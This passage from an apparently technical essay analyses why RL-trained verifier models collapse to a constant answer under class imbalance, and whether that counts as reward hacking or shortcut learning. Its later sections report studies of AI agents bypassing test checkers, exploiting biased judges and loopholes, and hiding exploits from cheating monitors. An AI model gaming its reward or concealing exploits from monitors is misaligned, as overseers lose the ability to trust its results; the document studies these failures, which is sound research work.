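In expectation, weighting has the same effect as sampling the classes equally, but the updates are noisier when one class is very rare. If 1% of the solutions are correct, a batch of 1,024 contains about ten of them, each with a weight of 50. By the usual formula for weighted averages, the batch is only as informative as about 41 equally weighted solutions. If all eight rollouts on a correct solution answer False, their advantages are zero regardless of the weight.

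Equal sampling avoids the large weights but repeats the rare items. In a dataset of 10,000 solutions with 100 correct ones, one pass through the wrong solutions would show the model each correct solution 99 times. The rollouts would differ each time, but the solution and its label would stay the same, so the model could start to memorise them.

### Rewarding a stated probability

With the Brier reward, the best constant answer is the base rate rather than an extreme, but standard GRPO can undo this benefit through the same division by the standard deviation.

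Suppose the verifier ignores the solution, and in every group four rollouts state a 20% chance that it is correct and four state 30%. The table shows the rewards and the advantage of stating 20%. The advantage of stating 30% is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Reward for 20% | Reward for 30% | Advantage of 20%, no division | Advantage of 20%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.96 | 0.91 | +0.025 | +1 |
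| Correct solution | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.075 | −1 |

There are three wrong solutions for each correct one. Without the division, the pushes from the wrong and correct solutions cancel, and the model stays around the base rate of 25%. The division turns them into three pushes of +1 against one of −1, so the model learns to state 20%. The same happens with any other pair of values, so the stated probability would keep falling toward 0%. A team that uses the Brier reward on skewed data therefore needs to leave out the division.

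*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier with the Brier reward and without the division. The classifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, read a task and another model's response, reasoned about them, and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the response exploited the scoring method instead of doing the task. The average reward stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 over 588 steps, and Quan and colleagues saw no drift toward an extreme.

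This run doesn't test the remedy on skewed data, because at most 52% of the training examples were positive. Its reward curve also can't rule out a constant answer, since answering 50% every time earns 0.75 on balanced data. AUROC is better evidence because it is 0.5 for any constant answer. It rose by about 0.035 on sources used in training and 0.018 on a source left out of training. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the team trained only one model.

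When asked to state a probability, the model also often fails to give a readable number. On the left-out source, only 61% of its answers contained one before training and 67.5% afterwards. Most of the failures happened because its reasoning reached the length limit. The reward ignored unreadable answers, so training did not directly discourage them.

Liu and Wang found in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) that stated confidence can still become nearly constant. Their model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answered questions with a list of factual claims and a confidence for each. The reward combined the correctness of the claims with the Brier reward for the confidences. As training raised the model's own base rate of correct claims, about 95% of its stated confidences rose above 0.9, whether or not the claim was true.

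To offset the imbalance, Liu and Wang gave extra weight to whichever kind of claim was rarer in the batch. Their weight for a kind of claim that occurs n times is

(1 − 0.999) / (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

In a batch with 840 correct claims and 160 wrong ones, each wrong claim would count 3.8 times as much as a correct one, compared with 5.25 times under full inverse-frequency weighting. With the 3.8 weight, the best constant confidence would fall from 84% to about 58%. This would remove the incentive to be highly confident about every claim, but stated confidence would no longer match how often claims are true.

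The weighting helped only slightly, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.154 to 0.143 and raising AUROC from 0.620 to 0.621. Liu and Wang then switched to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Each pair contained the same claims with different confidences, and AUROC rose to 0.648. They say GRPO's result was weak partly because it compares answers with different claims, so the correctness of the claims dominates the reward. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because all the rollouts in a group judge the same input. The Brier reward may therefore work better for verdicts than it did here.

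Pandey and Jin's BinaryPPO uses confidence differently. Its reward depends on whether the verdict is right and on the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The training objective also includes cross-entropy and an entropy bonus. With the method's main settings, two small models reached 94% to 99% accuracy on eight two-answer tasks.

These results are hard to interpret. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the reward as printed is negative for right verdicts and positive for wrong ones. Other signs in the objective are also inconsistent. The cross-entropy term alone could stop a model from settling on one answer, as the earlier derivation showed. The supervised baseline for Qwen reached only 55% on film reviews after 20 passes through the data, hardly better than the untrained model, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over supervised training.

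The ordinary PPO baseline may contain an unreported collapse. On a fact-checking task with 10,000 claims, the Qwen and Gemma models both scored exactly 39.97%, which suggests both gave the same constant answer. If so, they had settled on the less common label, which the base rates can't explain.

### Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and warm starts

An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its choices unpredictable. Consider the verifier that ignores its input, with an accuracy reward and no division by the standard deviation. If the bonus is γ times the entropy of the verdict, and a share q of the solutions are wrong, training settles where

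log-odds of False = (2q − 1)/γ

With q at 0.75, a bonus of 0.01 gives log-odds of 50 for False, so the model answers False practically every time. A bonus of 0.1 lowers the share of False answers to 99.3%, and a bonus of about 0.23 lowers it to 90%. At that last setting, 57% of groups of eight would contain both verdicts and so still provide a training signal, but the model's most likely answer would still be False for every solution.

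A strong entropy bonus somewhat reduces accuracy on clear cases. With γ at 0.23, a model would still give the wrong verdict in about 1% of its samples even when the right one is certain. If the software averages entropy over all the tokens in a response, most of the bonus rewards varied wording in the reasoning instead of varied verdicts.

A KL penalty works the same way, except that it pulls the model toward its starting point. With a penalty weight of β, the log-odds can move (2q − 1)/β from their starting value. At a weight of 0.001, which Zhou and colleagues used, that distance is 500 in the running example, so the penalty sets no practical limit.

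Their MIMIC run without balancing also began from a supervised warm start on class-balanced data, but it still drifted to flagging 6% of patients. The warm start and a small KL penalty therefore didn't prevent a partial collapse, though the run doesn't show whether the drift would have been worse without them. A warm start can still be useful because it gives the model a readable format and some skill at the task before reward training.

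In the most direct test of an entropy bonus, Pandey and Jin removed it, and average accuracy over the eight tasks fell from 97.3% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 97.6% to 28.6% for Gemma. However, many of the scores on individual tasks are too low to come from a constant answer. Gemma scored 4.8% on film reviews, where its PPO baseline had scored 50%, and 2.0% on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. A model that is wrong 98% of the time can tell the classes apart very well but swaps their labels. The result therefore shows that training went badly wrong without the bonus, but not that the bonus prevents constant answers.

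A second ablation in the same study, on equal sampling of the classes, averaged 81.8% for Qwen and 91.2% for Gemma. According to the heading, the test removed equal sampling, but according to the text, it used equal sampling without the new objective. It is therefore unclear which of the two changes lowered the scores.

### What balanced training costs at the true base rate

A classifier trained on balanced data learns a prior that makes both answers equally likely. If one of them is rare in deployment, the classifier will give that answer too often. Suppose a verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions has 90% recall on both, and a team uses it where only 1% of solutions are correct. Among 10,000 solutions, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 10.8% of the solutions, and only 8.3% of those are correct.

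If the model gives probabilities, Bayes' rule corrects them. Let r₀ be the share of correct solutions in training and r the share in deployment. Then

deployment odds = model's odds × [r/(1 − r)] / [r₀/(1 − r₀)]

For a change from 50% to 1%, the last factor is 1/99. A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The correction changes these to 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%, which matches the precision in the example. The team can also leave the probabilities alone and move the threshold. A corrected probability of 50% corresponds to a stated probability of 99%, so to maximize accuracy, the team would accept True only when the stated probability is above 99%.

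At that threshold, this verifier would never output True if its strongest evidence supported only a 90% probability. It would again give a constant answer, this time by deliberate choice, because always answering False is 99% accurate here. A team that finds this unacceptable doesn't want the highest accuracy, and it needs to decide how much worse a missed correct solution is than a false approval. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the right threshold is a corrected probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%, which corresponds to a stated probability of about 83%. The verifier would then output True when its stated probability is 90%.

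The correction works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, and rewarding plain verdicts doesn't train a model to produce calibrated probabilities. With balanced classes and an accuracy reward, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering True every time the evidence makes True 60% likely, so the share of True verdicts among its rollouts can be 100% when the real probability is 60%. Sixteen rollouts are also too few to represent a threshold of 99%, because the highest share below 100% is 15/16, or about 94%. A team can fix the calibration by comparing the model's scores with known labels on held-out data, but that data must contain enough rare items to measure.

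The formula also assumes that only the base rate changes and the solutions within each class stay the same, which can be false for data from a new source. Quan and colleagues trained supervised detectors and tested each on a source it hadn't seen. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the Brier penalty also rose, from 0.180 to 0.190. The detectors ranked examples better but gave less accurate probabilities, a problem that correcting for the base rate can't fix.

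### When an imbalance does little harm

A mild imbalance may not need a remedy. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models at NVIDIA to judge whether a response meets a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy. In their data, 64.6% of the labels were Yes and 35.4% No. One model, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, learned to predict the label as a single word and scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, a test for reward models.

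This model's score for a response is the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No, and the benchmarks check whether the better response gets the higher score. A general preference for Yes raises both scores equally without changing their order, which limits the harm that an imbalance can do. The model was also trained directly on labels rather than through a reward for its sampled verdicts, so its training didn't push it to settle on one answer.

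Balancing can also do harm if it shrinks the dataset. Equalising these labels by discarding Yes examples would remove about 29% of the data. When Wang and colleagues applied a stricter quality filter that cut the dataset from 33,000 examples to 11,000, the RM-Bench score fell from 83.6 to 81.9. The filter also changed the mix of examples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

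The right remedy depends on why the model settled on one answer. A team can check whether the evidence is too weak by comparing a capable model's recall on the same inputs with the break-even condition.

| Cause | Suitable change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label dominates training, but the model could learn the difference | Balance the groups that contain both verdicts | More rollouts per update, repeated rare items, too many rare verdicts in deployment |
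| The evidence is too weak to beat the constant answer on accuracy | Weight the classes by the cost of errors, or reward stated probabilities without dividing by the standard deviation | More false alarms, or a threshold to choose |
| Right answers are harder to produce for one class | Scale the advantages by class, or ask for a simpler answer | Lower precision, or less detailed output |
| The verifier can confirm only one verdict | Pay more for that verdict at first, then less | Too many such verdicts if the pay is too high |
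| A judge model makes more errors on one class | Check verdicts against known labels and use the judge only for the reasoning | The price of labelling |
| The model has already stopped giving one answer | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the training there | The training time since that checkpoint |

In the last case, a team without a usable earlier checkpoint can instead switch to supervised training on the labels for a while, since cross-entropy doesn't need the model to sample True first. Reward training can resume once both verdicts appear in the rollouts again, but the model will drift back to the same answer unless the team has also removed the original cause.

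## Is it reward hacking, a shortcut, or the right answer to the wrong question?

Yang and colleagues call their verifier's drift toward False reward hacking. Su and colleagues use the same term for a detector that defaults to empty lists, and also say it learns shortcuts. A third description is that training worked correctly, but the reward didn't properly capture what the team wanted. Each description places the fault somewhere different and so implies a different fix.

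### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "reward hacking" informally for cases where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats the designer's purpose. In its example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. A verifier that always answers False also earns its reward without looking at the input, but it gets only 0.75, while the robot gets the full reward. If the verifier could reach 90% recall on both classes, always answering False wouldn't maximise the reward, and this description wouldn't fit.

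Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. It compares the proxy reward, which the team trains on, with the true reward, which measures what the team wants. If J is a policy's expected reward, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. π′ doesn't have to be optimal under the proxy, so the definition can also cover a training run that stops early.

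The table applies this to two runs that end with the verifier always answering False. The proxy is accuracy, which rises in both.

| What the team wants | Start: random answers | Start: 70% model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Recall for True | 0.50 → 0 | 0.70 → 0 |

If the team wants accuracy, the proxy and the true reward are the same, so reward hacking is impossible. If the team wants balanced accuracy, the second run is reward hacking, but the first isn't, because the true reward never fell during that run. If the team wants to find correct solutions, both runs are reward hacking.

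We learn little just from knowing that a reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a model can choose any mixture of behaviours, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one is constant. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are therefore hackable even if only 51% of the solutions being classified are wrong and should be labelled False. With that split, raising recall for False by 10 points and lowering recall for True by 10.2 points would raise accuracy by 0.1 points and lower balanced accuracy by 0.1 points. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

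*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which here could be the model before reward training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Suppose the base policy is the 70% model and the team wants balanced accuracy. If the evidence is never stronger than 3 to 1, the optimal policy under an accuracy reward always answers False, and the reward is hackable. If 90% recall on both classes is possible, the optimal policy has a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, so the reward isn't hackable, even if one run gets stuck answering False every time.

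### What the two teams wanted

Yang and colleagues wanted better answers from a solver. If the verifier always answers False, their weighted vote becomes a plain majority vote, because each candidate gets a fixed weight of 0.15 in addition to any weight from the verifier. The table compares this majority vote with the team's fine-tuned verifiers before reward training. The honesty score is the average result per question multiplied by 100, where a right answer counts as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and declining to answer as 0.

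| | Fine-tuned verifier | Always False |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right, smaller model | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| Answers right, larger model | 62.2% | 61.8% |
| Honesty score, smaller model | 20.5 | 0 |
| Honesty score, larger model | 30.2 | 0 |

If the skewed run started from one of these verifiers and collapsed completely, the collapse would have barely changed the vote. But the system would have lost its ability to decline selectively, because it would have declined every question. So even within one project, whether the collapse was reward hacking depends on which use of the verifier it is judged by.

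The gap between reward and goal is easier to see in the hallucination study. Its evaluation metric is an F1 score that pools the marked characters of all texts, so an empty list on a clean text earns the full reward but adds nothing to the score. Since about 55% of the training texts are clean, a model that always gave an empty list would earn an average reward of 0.55 but have a pooled F1 of 0.

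The trained model did not go that far, and its F1 ended far above the 16.2% it had before training. Su and colleagues describe reward hacking as raising the reward without improving detection. That description doesn't fit the run as a whole, but it could fit the later part, when recall declined, if F1 fell while the reward rose. CAPO's higher final score shows that GRPO missed a possible improvement, not that its F1 fell.

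Moya and colleagues apply the idea to single responses, calling a response a hack if the verifier accepts it although it is wrong. Under an exact label check, an always-False model produces no hacks, because it earns a reward only when the solution really is wrong. Hacks become possible when wrong verdicts can earn a reward, for example when a judge accepts some False verdicts on correct solutions.

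Hacks also become possible if the team wants more than the verdict. Yang and colleagues wanted useful critiques, but their reward depended only on the boxed word. A critique that invented an error but reached the right verdict would be a hack in this sense.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it does well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions change.

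Geirhos and colleagues contrast this with a rule that answers "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel. Every image does, so the rule gives a constant answer. They don't count it as a shortcut because it performs poorly even on the training data.

If 99% of the images showed stars, a classifier that always answered "star" would be 99% accurate in training and on a test set with the same proportions, but it would fail if moons became common. A constant answer like this fits the definition of a shortcut. It is the limiting case because it uses no feature of the input.

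The analogy with shortcuts doesn't extend to detection. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, because ordinary test data can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule. Ordinary test data are enough to reveal a constant answer, since recall is 100% for one class and 0% for the other. Unfamiliar data may even be less useful. If a team tested the verifier on a new branch of mathematics where 75% of the solutions were also wrong, its accuracy would stay at 75%.

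Another of their examples lies between a constant answer and an ordinary shortcut. A network trained to find pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions, having learned little about pneumonia itself.

A solution verifier could use question difficulty in a similar way. Suppose 70% of the solutions are for hard questions, where 90% are wrong, and 30% are for easy questions, where 40% are wrong. Overall, 75% are still wrong. A model that answers False on every hard question and True on every easy one is right 81% of the time, with a recall of 72% for True and 84% for False. It beats the 70% model without checking any solution.

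To remove this shortcut, the team would need to balance the two classes within each level of difficulty. If they balanced the classes only overall, the shortcut would still be right 78% of the time. Measuring recall at each level would reveal the problem, because the model gives only one answer within a level.

### The right answer to the wrong question

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by their cause. Maximising a wrong objective does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Accidents can also happen when the objective is right, because there is too little data, the data is poorly chosen or the model is too weak.

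A constant answer can be tested by asking whether the best possible classifier, trained on the same reward, would also give it. If so, the model has learned what was rewarded, and the fault lies in the reward. Otherwise, training fell short of the best solution under that reward.

The hospital-readmission task that Zhou and colleagues studied probably comes closest to having the wrong objective. The model trained without balancing was slightly more accurate than the balanced one, so a team that prefers the balanced model wants something other than accuracy.

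A constant answer can also be the right answer to the right question if the evidence is weak and both kinds of error are equally harmful, in which case the team doesn't need a classifier.

The line between a wrong objective and poorly chosen data is less clear here than in Amodei and colleagues' scheme. A team that trains on three wrong solutions for each correct one has chosen how much each class counts, which is part of the objective. Balancing the classes changes both the data and the reward for a constant answer. So although balancing worked in Yang and colleagues' study, that doesn't show whether the original run had a wrong objective or stopped short of a better policy.

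### How it differs from agents that cheat

In current discussions of AI agents, reward hacking usually means working around a test. The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or takes a prohibited action. A verifier that always answers False does neither, since False is one of its two permitted answers.

In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, and submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checker in 10.2%. The defences caught all 132 of these bypasses, and none earned a reward. No such defence could catch a constant answer under an exact label check, because each rewarded verdict is correct, and someone would have to compare many verdicts to see the problem.

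A model also has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praising answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of them and never appeared in the other two, probably because the model rarely produced the favoured behaviour in those settings.

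Hacking tended to start earlier when the favoured behaviour was more common among successful answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the behaviour is equally common among successful and unsuccessful answers. It ranged from 0.53 to 1.09 in the six settings. In the running example, the same calculation for the verdict False gives 9 if the model guesses each verdict equally often, and would give 1 if the classes were balanced. The comparison is rough because it extends a pattern from six runs to a different kind of task, but it shows that a model needs little searching to find a constant answer.

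The timing of an exploit is also harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half the rollouts used one. A model that used the loophole more often at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it varied between repeats of the same set-up. For a classifier that ignores its input, the class shares alone are enough to predict the direction of drift from the first step, but not how far a real model will drift.

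Reward hacking and shortcuts have a common source, because reward training reinforces whatever earns more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their task specifications. The difference in how hard the two are to find is one of degree. Some exploits are nearly as easy to find as a constant answer, while a model might have to search for a shortcut based on question difficulty.

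### Why the name matters

Each description calls for different evidence and a different response. The last row covers a run that none of the three describes well.

| Description | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A goal the team has stated gets worse as the reward rises | Bring the reward closer to the goal, or stop training earlier |
| Shortcut | Accuracy falls when the base rates or the mix of questions change | Change the training data so that the rule no longer works |
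| Wrong objective | The best available classifier also gives one answer | Put the cost of each kind of error into the reward |
| Training that stopped short | Another classifier earns much more under the same reward | Keep the reward and change the training |

Skalse and colleagues suggest preventing hacking by limiting either optimisation or the policies a model can choose. Stopping early helps when the true reward rises and then falls, as recall did in the hallucination study. It helps less if the model drifts toward one answer before it has learned anything.

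Searching the transcripts for suspicious actions helps catch agents that cheat, but it would find nothing unusual in a verifier that writes a normal analysis and always ends with False. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva also warn that adding a cheating monitor to the reward can lead a model to hide its exploits. Counting verdicts by class carries little of this risk, because the counts will show any constant answer.

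The term also affects what people infer about a model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, a security startup, treats cheating on minor tasks as a sign of larger problems where more is at stake. A verifier's drift toward preferring one word is poor evidence of such problems. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results, and the same caution applies to calling a constant answer a strategy.

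One argument for calling all of these cases reward hacking is that a single term makes related failures easier to find in the literature. Geirhos and colleagues already treat reward hacking as what happens when a reward function contains shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also called the problem reward hacking and still fixed it by balancing the data, so the broad name did them no visible harm. But the name doesn't show whether the evidence is too weak for a better classifier. When it is, a team could spend months improving its training when it first needs to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more correct solution.
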